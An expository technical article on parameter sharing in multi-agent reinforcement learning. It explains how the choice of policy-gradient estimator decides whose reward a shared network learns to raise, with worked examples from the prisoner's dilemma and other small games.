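# Whose reward a shared policy learns to pursue: gradient estimators for agents that run on one network

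## What does it mean for several agents to share one policy?

Parameter sharing is a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning in which one neural network chooses the actions of several agents. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and giving it numerical rewards. It is multi-agent when several learners act in the same surroundings and affect one another. Each agent may collect its own rewards, but the network has a single set of weights, so one update rule determines how all those rewards change the agents' behavior. Some versions of this rule train each agent to increase its own reward, while others also train it to increase the rewards of the agents that share its weights.

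Code that looks almost the same can produce either outcome. To see how, a reader needs to know what a policy and a return are, and how a program can estimate the effect of its weights on its return using only samples of play.

### Policies, returns and gradients

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and gets back a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Usually the policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples one according to those probabilities. In current work the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for all of its weights.

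An episode is one complete run, such as a full game of chess. An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it receives in an episode. Many researchers discount the rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps into the episode by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The policy samples its actions, and the environment is often random too, so the same weights produce different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims to increase the expected return, J(θ), which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The gradient ∇J(θ) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which J changes as that weight increases. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the weights, then repeats the procedure with the new weights.

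The trouble is that J depends on the environment, and the learner usually has no formula for the environment. The score-function estimator gets around this. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard derivation. Write τ for the record of one episode, R(τ) for its return, P(τ; θ) for its probability, and π(a | o; θ) for the probability that the policy chooses action a after observation o. Then:

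```
∇J(θ) = ∇ Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ)
      = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P(τ; θ)
      = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)
      = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | o_t; θ) ]
```

The third line uses the identity ∇P = P ∇log P. The fourth uses the fact that P(τ; θ) is a product of the probabilities with which the environment produced each new situation and those with which the policy chose each action. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and only the policy's terms remain. The result is an average over episodes, which a program can estimate by playing episodes, without a model of the environment.

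The learner plays an episode, works out for each action the change of weights that would have made that action more probable, multiplies that change by the return, and moves the weights by the result. Actions from high-return episodes get a bigger push than actions from low-return ones. Murphy calls the algorithm that repeats these steps REINFORCE.

The formula gives the correct gradient in a simple case. Suppose a policy consists of one number p, the probability of choosing "left", and the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The expected return is p, so its slope is 1. The estimator gives 1/p when the agent chooses left (the gradient of log p, times a return of 1) and 0 when it chooses right. The agent chooses left with probability p, so the average estimate is p × 1/p = 1. Any single estimate is either too large or zero, so practitioners average over many episodes and look for ways to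 reduce the noise.

One way to reduce noise in the gradient estimate is to multiply each action's term only by the rewards that come after it. An action cannot influence earlier rewards, so the terms that pair it with those rewards average to zero, and dropping these terms does not change the expected gradient.

The derivation assumes that θ does not appear in the environment's factors. This is obviously true for a single agent, but it is false if the environment includes other agents that run on the same weights.

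### One network, several agents

The practice in its present form dates from 2016 and 2017. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had to invent a signalling code to solve a task together. In one variant, they trained a single network for all the agents. The network estimated the value of each action, and the agents mostly picked the action with the highest estimate. Each agent fed its own observations and index number into the network and kept its own running memory. After training, each agent ran on its own copy of the network and could reach the others only through the communication channel. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied sharing to several algorithms, including one from the policy-gradient family, to which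 the score-function estimator belongs. The underlying idea is older than deep learning. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Tan.

In the procedure Gupta and colleagues describe, all the agents act for a while under the current policy. At each time step, the program passes agent i's observation through the network to get action probabilities, then samples an action for agent i. It does the same for each of the other agents, using the same weights but a separate draw. This produces one trajectory per agent. For every action, the program estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result. It then pools all of this into one batch and computes one new set of weights, limiting how far the policy can move in a single update. Below,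 "copy" means an agent that runs on a shared policy in this way.

They compared sharing with two alternatives. A centralized controller takes in every agent's observations and chooses all their actions jointly, so the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In one of their tasks, eight pursuers on a grid had five moves each, which makes 5⁸, or 390,625, joint actions. Splitting the output by agent reduces the controller's outputs to 40, but it still takes all eight observations as input. Concurrent learning gives each agent a separate network. That suits agents with different jobs, but memory and computation grow with the number of agents, and no agent learns from another's experience. In their experiments both concurrent learning and sharing beat the centralized controller, and they chose sharing for the rest of the paper because it scaled best. They used it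 to train 200 pursuers on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where a capture required at least 16 pursuers.

Sharing a policy saves memory and gives the network more data. Eight copies produce eight trajectories per episode for one network to learn from, whereas eight separate networks would get one each. Foerster and colleagues also credit the smaller number of parameters with faster learning. Sharing is useful in competitive games too, because when one policy plays both sides, the opponent improves whenever the learner does, and nobody has to build a series of ever stronger opponents. Terry and colleagues point out that parameter sharing in a competitive game is the most basic form of self-play.

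One current use of a shared policy is self-play with language models. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model plays both sides of text-based zero-sum games. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model speaks for every participant in a group conversation. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a setup in which the system prompt specifies which player the model is.

*Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most multi-agent methods for teams now share parameters, but that a shared network is often impractical outside simulation. This objection seems to me to apply more to training than to use, since trained copies of the network can run separately, as they did for Foerster and colleagues.

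### What the agent indicator does

A network gives the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same input. Two agents that share a network and have identical observations therefore draw their actions from the same probabilities, even when the task needs one to go left and the other right. The usual remedy is an agent indicator, an extra input that identifies the agent. It is often a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in the position assigned to that agent and zeros elsewhere. The football experiments in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) include such a vector because sharing can make the players on a team behave too similarly.

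Terry and colleagues prove that a single policy can represent any collection of separate policies if every observation agent i receives includes an indicator, the number i. No two agents then receive the same input, so the shared policy can use the number to act as that agent's separate policy would. They present this as a proof that sharing with an indicator allows convergence to optimal policies. I read it as proving only that a suitable single policy exists. The proof contains no update rule, so it cannot show whether training will find that policy, or whose return training raises along the way.

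Real networks also fall short of the ideal one in the proof. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, under one-hot indication, agents differ only in the weights that lead from the indicator into the first hidden layer. Only one entry of the indicator is 1, so each agent in effect gets its own constant added to that layer and shares everything else. The input also grows by one entry for every agent added.

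An indicator widens the range of behavior that one set of weights can hold. Whose reward to pursue is a separate choice, and it was hard to see in the founding papers. Foerster and colleagues gave all agents one team reward, so each agent served itself by serving the team. Gupta and colleagues also worked on cooperative tasks, but they compared a global reward, which all agents receive jointly, with a local reward, which goes only to the agents involved in a success or failure. They reported that local rewards consistently made training converge better, though they still judged the resulting policies by the global reward. The choice affects what the policy does once the agents' interests diverge, but in tasks where they want the same outcome, it can seem to affect only training speed.

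### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest useful case of divergent interests. Each of two players chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below go to the player whose action is on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game lasts one step, so a player's return is its payoff.

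Suppose a player cooperates with probability x and the other player with probability y, and the two draw their actions independently. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the first player's expected return:

u(x, y) = 3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy

The other player's expected return is the same expression with x and y swapped, u(y, x). A player's own cooperation always lowers its return, since x appears only with a minus sign. The other player's cooperation always raises it, because the terms in y add up to (4 − x)y and x is at most 1.

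Now suppose both players run on one shared policy. They receive the same input, with no indicator, so the network sets only one probability, and x = y = p. The copies can still act differently in a given game, because each draws its action separately. With p = 0.5, they do so half the time.

Suppose training has reached p = 0.5, where each copy's expected reward is 2.25, and consider a move to p = 0.6. Changing only a copy's own probability would lower its expected reward by 0.15, since u(0.6, 0.5) = 2.10, while changing only the other copy's probability would raise it by 0.35, since u(0.5, 0.6) = 2.60. With shared weights, both probabilities change at once, and each copy's expected reward rises to 2.44.

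Whether an update should raise or lower p depends on how it treats the other player. Murphy's account of self-play treats the other player as part of the environment, to which the learner adapts. On that view, cooperating only lowers a copy's own return, so p should fall. But both players use the same weights, so an update to p also changes how the other player behaves. When that effect is included, p should rise. Both updates aim to increase each copy's own return, so the instruction to maximize reward doesn't determine which way p should go.

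## Which terms does each estimator contain, and whose return does it raise?

With a single agent, the score-function estimator combines one return with one list of actions. When several copies of the agent share a policy, each has its own return and list of actions, so the programmer has to decide which return multiplies the log-probability gradients of which actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that choice determines whether p rises or falls.

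### The table of terms

Write R_i for copy i's return in an episode. Write g_j for copy j's score, which is the sum of ∇log π(a | o; θ) over all the actions copy j took. Two copies give four products:

| | Copy 1's score | Copy 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1's return | R₁g₁ | R₁g₂ |
| Copy 2's return | R₂g₁ | R₂g₂ |

The diagonal cells pair a copy's return with its own actions, and the other cells pair it with another copy's actions. With n copies the table has n rows and n columns. The common estimators differ only in which cells they add up:

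```
own-return:         Σ_i R_i g_i              (the diagonal)
summed-return:      (Σ_i R_i) (Σ_j g_j)      (every cell)
one-return joint:   R_1 (Σ_j g_j)            (one row)
```

In code, the own-return and summed-return estimators can differ by as little as whether the program sums before or after it multiplies.

All of these estimators are in use. In the language-model self-play of *Breaking the Impasse*, each turn is weighted only by the advantage of the player the model was acting as, which makes it an own-return estimator. The cooperative gradient that Blumenkamp and Prorok use for agents that exchange messages is a summed-return estimator. The one-return joint estimator results from applying the single-agent formula to "my return when I play against myself".

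### What each cell estimates

To see what a cell does on average, imagine for a moment that every copy has private weights, θ_1 to θ_n, and let J_i(θ_1, …, θ_n) be copy i's expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's factors and all the copies' action probabilities. Only copy j's action probabilities contain θ_j, so the derivation for a single agent goes through with θ_j in place of θ:

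```
∂J_i/∂θ_j = E[ R_i g_j ]
```

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) proves this for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, but the argument does not use that property. Setting all the private weights equal to θ puts the copies back on one network. Cell (i, j) estimates how fast copy i's return rises when copy j's behavior changes and everyone else's stays fixed. The diagonal cells estimate each copy's effect on its own return, and the rest estimate cross effects, meaning one copy's effect on another's return.

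Since all the copies change together, the full derivative of copy i's return is, by the chain rule, the sum of its partial derivatives, one for each copy, so it takes the whole of row i to estimate it. The expected values of the three estimators follow:

```
own-return:         Σ_i ∂J_i/∂θ_i
summed-return:      Σ_i Σ_j ∂J_i/∂θ_j  =  ∇ Σ_i J_i(θ, …, θ)
one-return joint:   Σ_j ∂J_1/∂θ_j      =  ∇ J_1(θ, …, θ)
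```

The summed-return estimator therefore raises the total return of all copies, and the one-return joint estimator raises the return of the chosen copy. Both account for how the update changes every copy's behavior. The own-return estimator leaves out how the update affects a copy's return by changing the other copies' behavior. A programmer gets this formula by treating the other copies as part of the environment.

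Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove the own-return result for the pooled training procedure of Gupta and colleagues. The average update equals the gradient of a randomly chosen agent's return with respect to that agent's policy alone, while all the others stay on the current policy. Using more agents per update makes the estimate less noisy but does not change what it estimates. Their result covers agents of different types, provided that each agent's reward does not depend on which of the others did what. (A policy at which no such change helps is their "shared equilibrium", the subject of the next section.)

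Whether the own-return estimator is biased depends on what it is used to estimate. It is an unbiased estimate of how copies could improve against fixed opponents, but it can have the wrong sign as an estimate of how a copy's return will change after the update.

### The prisoner's dilemma, cell by cell

The running example has exactly that problem. Take p, the probability of cooperating, as the only weight. A copy's score is then 1/p if it cooperates and −1/(1 − p) if it defects, which at p = 0.5 means +2 and −2. The four outcomes are equally likely (C stands for cooperate, D for defect, and copy 1's action comes first):

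| Actions | R₁, R₂ | g₁, g₂ | R₁g₁ | R₁g₂ | Own-return | Summed-return | One-return joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | −2, 2 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Average | | | −1.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 4 | 2 |

The estimators disagree because of the middle rows. When one copy defects against a cooperator, the own-return estimator weights the defector's action by 5 and the cooperator's by 0, which pushes the policy toward defecting. The other two estimators weight both actions equally. At p = 0.5 the scores of a cooperator and a defector then cancel, so these games contribute nothing and the update depends on the games in which the copies acted alike, where cooperation earned 3 and defection earned 1.

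For other values of p, differentiating u(x, y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy and then setting x = y = p gives −(1 + p) for the effect of a copy's own cooperation on its return, 4 − p for the cross effect, and 3 − 2p for the total. At p = 0.5 these are −1.5, +3.5 and +2, as in the table. For every p from 0 to 1, the own effect is negative, so the own-return estimator pushes cooperation down to 0, and the total is at least 1, so the other two estimators push cooperation up to 1. The summed-return update is twice the one-return joint update because it counts two equal returns. Doubling the learning rate for the one-return joint update would make the two equal.

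A network usually computes numbers that a softmax function turns into probabilities, rather than storing p directly. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the own-return REINFORCE update for this case, in which the chosen action's number moves in proportion to the return times one minus that action's probability. The average steps keep the same direction but shrink near p = 0 or p = 1, so training approaches pure defection or pure cooperation without reaching either.

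The same happens without shared weights. Separate learners who each follow their own return face the same slope of −(1 + y), where y is the other player's probability of cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that when such players meet only once, mutual defection is the only outcome from which neither gains by switching. Repeating the game makes lasting cooperation possible in principle, since a player can punish defection later, but ordinary training rarely finds it. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), REINFORCE self-play on a repeated prisoner's dilemma reached cooperation reliably only after the payoffs were changed to remove the dilemma, making cooperation each player's best choice regardless of what the other did.

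#### Counting the other copy in part

The own-return and summed-return estimators are the ends of a scale. Let w be the effective weight, the amount by which a unit of the other copy's return counts relative to a unit of one's own. The update per copy is then

```
−(1 + p) + w(4 − p) = (4w − 1) − (1 + w)p
```

With w = 0 this is the own-return update, and with w = 1 it is the full derivative. In between, the update is zero at

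```
p* = (4w − 1) / (1 + w)
```

The update is positive below p* and negative above it, so training settles at p*. The formula gives a probability only for w between 1/4 and 2/3. At w = 0.5, for example, the policy ends up cooperating two-thirds of the time. Training leads to full defection when w is below 1/4 and to full cooperation when w is above 2/3.

The limits come from the payoffs. When a copy cooperates, it lowers its own payoff by 1 + p and raises the other copy's by 4 − p, so the loss is a quarter of the gain when nobody cooperates and two-thirds of it when everybody does. In this game, therefore, a policy that weights the other copy's payoff at 70 percent of its own ends up behaving exactly like one that weights the two equally.

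### One return on both players' actions

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, use a one-return joint estimator on purpose. Their method trains an agent against a second network, the "detective", which learns to respond to the agent as profitably as it can. An agent that meets only such opponents comes to count on their leniency and may never learn to cooperate with itself. To correct this, the program also lets the agent play both sides of the game and adds an update of the form

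```
R₁ Σ_t ∇[ log π(a_t | s_t) + log π(b_t | s_t) ]
```

Here a_t and b_t are the two players' actions, and s_t stands for what each of them observes. The formula omits the second player's return, yet Aghajohari and colleagues call the update "self-play with reward sharing". They justify the name with a proof for symmetric games, which are games that are the same for both players. If both players use the same policy in such a game, swapping their roles turns any episode into an equally probable one with the returns exchanged. The two expected returns are therefore equal at every θ, and so are their gradients. The gradient of their sum is twice the gradient of either one, so following the gradient of one return is the same as following the gradient of the sum, up to that constant factor.

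The symmetry is essential. Suppose an agent indicator lets the shared policy tell the copies apart, and only copy 2 has a choice. It can give up 5 of its own reward to give copy 1 a reward of 1. The own-return estimator trains copy 2 not to do this because its own return would fall by 5, and the summed-return estimator does the same because the total would fall by 4. The one-return joint estimator trains copy 2 to make the sacrifice if the program always uses copy 1's return. A program can avoid this by choosing which copy's return to use at random in each episode, with equal probability, because the expected update is then the summed-return update divided by the number of copies.

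The same paper proves that in a symmetric zero-sum game the update averages to zero. Players that share a policy have equal expected returns, and these add up to zero, so both are zero whatever the policy does and their gradient is zero too. For example, suppose two players each pick 0 or 1, and if the numbers differ, the higher one takes a point from the lower. If they pick 1 with probabilities x and y, the first player's expected return is x − y. The own effect, through x, is +1 and the cross effect, through y, is −1, so the total is 0. The own-return estimator keeps only the own effect, so a shared policy trained with it learns to pick 1. A summed-return update is exactly zero each time the game is played, while a one-return joint update is noisy and zero only on average.

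This is why self-play for competitive games has to keep the two players' returns separate. Prajapat and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm in which one network plays both sides of a zero-sum game. It computes a separate term for each player's actions, then updates the weights to raise player 1's return through player 1's actions and lower it through player 2's. Further terms account for how the players' changes interact. Since player 2's return is the negative of player 1's, each player's actions still get credit for that player's own success. In a simulated soccer game, the self-play policy won slightly more often than its opponent, a policy trained with two separate networks. Prajapat and colleagues say this is probably because the self-play policy generalized better by using the game's symmetry.

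"Self-play" can refer to updates with opposite effects. Both papers use the term for training one network, but *Breaking the Impasse* uses an own-return estimator, while *Best Response Shaping* applies one player's return to every player's actions. The latter update has no effect in the kind of game that made self-play famous.

Aghajohari and colleagues also ran their method without the self-play update. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the full method learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Without the update, the agents learned to defect first and copy afterwards. Two copies of that policy never start cooperating, because each keeps copying the other's defection. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

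The difference was similar in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a 3-by-3 grid and taking the other player's coin counts as defection. Agents from the full method earned 0.33 against themselves, compared with 0.34 for a pair that always cooperates. Agents from the reduced version did not cooperate with themselves, and they exploited an opponent that always cooperated. This comparison is less controlled, because the two versions also had different learning rates for the agent's policy and kept different numbers of past agents for training the detective (512 with the update, 2,048 without it). But the result agrees with the one from the dilemma and with what one would expect from the gradient.

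The self-play update explains only part of tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues note that reward sharing alone would produce constant cooperation, even toward an opponent who defects. The agent learned to retaliate by training against the detective.

### When the off-diagonal cells are only noise

Many programs drop the off-diagonal cells, which is justified when the copies of a policy don't interact. Suppose two copies play in separate games on separate machines. Copy 2's actions cannot affect copy 1's return, so the average of R₁g₂ is the average of R₁ times the average of g₂. A score always averages to zero, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1 and some can rise only if others fall. The cell therefore averages to zero too, and including it only adds noise to the gradient estimate from each batch.

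Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, turn this into a general rule. They want to maximize the group's total reward, so they start from all the cells. If agent i's action at some moment cannot change agent j's expected future reward, given the situation and what the other agents are doing, then agent i's update at that moment can leave out agent j's reward without changing the expected gradient. The proof treats agent j's expected reward as a baseline, which can be subtracted because the action does not influence it. In their traffic example, two cars on a collision course have to count each other's rewards, while cars elsewhere can ignore them. Since no one knows in advance which agents affect each other, their method trains a network to estimate it.

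The experiments compare this method with an own-return version ("greedy") and a summed-return version ("shared"), judging all three by the group's reward. In one task, each of 30 agents had to reach a goal, but its reward depended only on how much closer its partner got. The diagonal terms are therefore pure noise, and all the useful information is in the off-diagonal terms. The own-return agents made no significant progress, while the summed-return agents learned. In another task, agents could earn reward faster by entering the nearest goal region, even when this penalized every member of the other team. The nearest region was the wrong one about half the time, and the own-return agents learned what Freed and colleagues call a severely suboptimal strategy. The own-return estimator still worked as designed, because the penalties fell on agents other than the one acting.

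When both colliding agents received a penalty, a selfish agent already had a reason to avoid collisions, and agents learned fastest at first with own-return training. Own-return training lost that lead when the designers instead penalized every agent except those that collided.

Keeping every cell makes the gradient estimate noisier. Freed and colleagues measured this noise in the paired task by computing 100 gradient estimates, each from a separate episode, at several stages of training. Late in training, the variance with all the cells was more than ten times the variance with only the relevant ones.

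Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive an upper limit on this variance and describe the limit as growing roughly linearly with the number of agents. But if every reward estimate has the same variance V, their formula for M agents gives M²V. The variance grows in proportion to M if the errors in the estimates are uncorrelated. Either way, a designer with hundreds of agents has a strong practical reason to drop cells.

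Dropping the cell is safe if the cross effect is zero, because the objective stays the same and learning is faster. In the prisoner's dilemma the cross effect is +3.5, and dropping the cell reverses the update. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaling other agents' terms by a learned attention weight worked better than keeping or discarding them at a cutoff. If that weight falls below 1 for an agent whose reward the action does affect, the update counts only part of that agent's reward, much like a w between 0 and 1 that differs from pair to pair.

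### The same choice inside PPO

Most current programs use proximal policy optimization (PPO) rather than plain REINFORCE. PPO takes several steps on the same batch of experience. For each action it computes a ratio r, the probability of the action under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that collected the data. It then raises the average of

```
min( r·A,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )
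```

where A is the advantage and the clip function cuts r off at the given limits. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more probable by a factor of 1 + ε, there is no further gain from pushing it. The method is common with shared policies: in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), agents with the same observations and actions share both the policy and the network that estimates future reward.

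At the first step on a batch every ratio is 1, and the gradient of an action's ratio is the gradient of its log-probability. The table of terms therefore carries over, with advantages in place of returns. A program may use a separate ratio for each agent, or one joint ratio, the product of them all. The gradient of the product is the sum of all the agents' scores, which gives these combinations:

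| Ratio | Advantage | Cells at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| One per agent | That agent's own | Diagonal |
| One per agent | Sum over all agents | Every cell |
| Joint | One chosen agent's | One row |
| Joint | Sum over all agents | Every cell |

A joint ratio cannot produce the diagonal, because it applies the same advantage to all the agents' actions. Either kind of training is possible with separate ratios, so finding them in a program is not enough to tell whose reward counts. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026), for example, uses a separate ratio for each agent but computes a single advantage from the team's reward, so someone who checked only the ratios would mistake it for own-return training.

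The weight on the other agents' advantages can also change during play. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives one such formula, Advantage Alignment, which comes from earlier work on agents that try to influence how others learn. It multiplies the other agents' advantages by agent i's discounted advantages from earlier in the episode, then adds the result to agent i's own advantage. Unlike a fixed w, this weight can reward reciprocity. If agent i has done better than expected so far, its update favors actions that help the others. If it has done worse, the weight is negative and the update favors actions that hurt them.

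After the first step, the ratios move away from 1 and the clipping limits begin to matter. *Joint action loss for proximal policy optimization* (2023) describes how, for a single agent whose action has several parts, PPO ignores the data for the whole action when the joint ratio leaves the permitted range. With 27 agents, if each one's action becomes 1 percent more probable, the joint ratio rises to about 1.31. This exceeds the common limit of 1.2, although each separate ratio is well within it.

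Even so, joint clipping did better in StarCraft battles. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) found that it outperformed separate clipping with both 10 and 27 agents, and that the gap was larger when the clipping limits were wider. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) also got better results and steadier gradients from clipping the product than from clipping each factor before multiplying. These results concern the stability of training when agents cooperate, and don't show what happens when their interests conflict.

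Clipping can also cause two formulas that agree at the first step to differ later. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, gives an example with two responses whose advantages are +1 and −1. Suppose both have the ratio 1.3 and ε is 0.2. If the program averages the advantages first, they cancel and there is no update. If it clips first, the positive term counts as 1.2 and the negative one as −1.3, so their average is −0.05. The same arithmetic applies to two copies of a policy in a zero-sum game with a joint ratio. The remainder pushes the ratio back down toward the permitted range, which slows the policy's drift without favoring either player.

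## Where does own-return training of a shared policy settle?

In the prisoner's dilemma, own-return training takes a shared policy to full defection from any starting point. In other games, the same update can settle at different policies depending on where training starts, or it can cycle indefinitely.

### Every copy steps at once

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) studies separate learners, each with its own weights and its own loss (a return with the sign reversed). Each learner computes the gradient of its loss with respect to its own weights, treating the other learners as fixed, and then all the learners update at once. Together, these gradients, one block per learner, form the game's simultaneous gradient.

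Own-return training of a shared policy is this procedure with every learner standing at the same point. In a symmetric game, identical learners have identical slopes, so on average they stay identical and one network can hold them all. Write f(x, y) for the expected return of a copy that plays policy x while every other copy plays y. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

```
θ  ←  θ + η ∇₁ f(θ, θ)
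```

where η is the learning rate and ∇₁ treats only the first θ as variable. After the step, the new weights fill both places in f.

### What counts as an equilibrium

When agents differ in type, one function f is not enough. Vadori and colleagues train merchants that differ in which customers they can reach and how much unsold stock they tolerate. They define V̂(π₁, π₂) as the expected return of a randomly chosen agent that plays π₁ while all the others play π₂. In this notation, their result from the previous section is that the average pooled update equals the slope of V̂ in its first argument.

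V̂ is also the payoff of a two-player game in which a move consists of choosing a whole policy. Vadori and colleagues compare it to two people who each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white. The program has to play both colors well. A shared equilibrium is a policy π* that is a best reply to itself in this game:

```
V̂(π, π*)  ≤  V̂(π*, π*)     for every policy π
```

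In an ε-shared equilibrium, no deviation gains more than ε.

This definition compares π* with every other policy, while a gradient depends only on policies very close to the current one. Vadori and colleagues bridge the gap with an assumption they call extended transitivity. It requires a bounded score T such that every profitable deviation also raises the score. Precisely, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, for all policies x and y,

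```
if  V̂(y, x) − V̂(x, x) > ε,  then  T(y) − T(x) > δ
```

They describe T as the skill the policy is learning. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition. If one copy changes its probability of cooperating from x to y while the other stays at x, the first copy gains (x − y)(1 + x). Since 1 + x is at most 2, a gain above ε means its probability of cooperating has dropped by more than ε/2. T can therefore be the probability of defecting, with δ = ε/2, which makes defection the "skill" in this game.

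Under extended transitivity, their main theorem guarantees that an ε-shared equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, and that training can reach one in finitely many steps if each new policy gains more than ε against the previous one. Each such step raises T by more than δ, and T is bounded, so there can be only finitely many of them. When no policy gains more than ε against the current one, the current one is an ε-shared equilibrium by definition. An exact shared equilibrium also exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many states, actions and types.

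A small gradient step can gain less than ε even when the policy is far from an ε-shared equilibrium. At p = 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a gradient step to p = 0.49 gains 0.015, while a jump to full defection would gain 0.75, so for ε = 0.1 only the jump gains more than ε. Vadori and colleagues extend the theorem to gradient updates that each gain more than ε and conclude that the endpoint is an ε-shared equilibrium. That follows only if no policy, however far from the gradient's path, would still gain more than ε, and a gradient that has shrunk to zero does not establish this.

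A flat reward curve doesn't show that a shared policy has reached an equilibrium. Vadori and colleagues ran experiments with 5 to 10 merchants and 500 customers, in which a second program adjusted the mix of merchant types during training. In one run with a baseline method for choosing the mix, one type's reward leveled off below zero, although a merchant can always earn zero by doing nothing. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the mix, which left the merchants too little time to adapt.

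*Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (Vadori, Ardon and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on currency trading, derives convergence rates under a similar transitivity assumption. It also notes that no algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in general games of this kind, with many players, continuous states and actions, and partly conflicting interests.

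### Several equilibria, and poor ones

Even when training reaches an equilibrium, the copies may be worse off than they could be. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) illustrates this with policy-gradient self-play on two small games.

In the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 1. Two players who both hunt stag get, say, 1.5 each, but a lone stag hunter gets 0. If the shared policy hunts stag with probability p, a copy's own effect on its return is 1.5p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. The full derivative, which includes the cross effect, is 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. A policy that starts at p = 0.5 therefore learns to hunt hare under own-return training and stag under summed-return training. Both endpoints are shared equilibria. In the simulations, self-play with policy gradients ended with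 hare from most starting points.

In Hawk-Dove, two doves share food and get 1 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it 0, and two hawks injure each other. Suppose each injured hawk gets −1. If the policy plays hawk with probability h, the own effect is 1 − 2h, so training settles at h = 0.5, where each copy earns 0.5 on average. Two copies that always played dove would earn 1 each, and following the full derivative, −4h, would move the policy toward that outcome. Bouteiller and colleagues found that self-play reached the mixed equilibrium regardless of where it started.

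In Hawk-Dove, sharing weights also changes the outcome, even with the same estimator. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that two separate learners who kept meeting each other would settle into one hawk and one dove. At h = 0.5 neither has a reason to change, but random sampling soon makes one slightly more hawkish, and then the other does better as a dove. Copies on one network without an indicator cannot split this way, because any change reaches both.

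### Why training can go in circles

All of these policies have a single weight, so the update is always the slope of some function. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the update −(1 + p) is the slope of −p − p²/2. Training climbs this function and has to stop at its top, even though the function is not the expected return of any copy, which is 1 + 3p − p². With two or more weights, there may be no such function, and training may not settle.

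Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. The winner takes 1 from the loser, and a tie pays nothing. Use the probabilities themselves as the weights, and let each word below stand for the probability of that action. The own-return update is then

```
change in rock      ∝  scissors − paper
change in paper     ∝  rock − scissors
change in scissors  ∝  paper − rock
```

Suppose the policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next policy is 0.5 rock, 0.275 paper and 0.225 scissors. Paper gains because it beats rock, the most common move. Once paper is common, scissors does well, and then rock again. For very small steps, the sum of the three squared probabilities stays constant, so the policy moves in a circle around the even mix.

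No function can have this update as its gradient. Gradient ascent increases the function it climbs, so the function would have to rise all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value. Extended transitivity fails for the same reason. Switching from rock to paper is profitable against rock, from paper to scissors against paper, and from scissors to rock against scissors, so T would have to rise three times and end where it began. The game has a shared equilibrium, the even mix, but training does not reach it.

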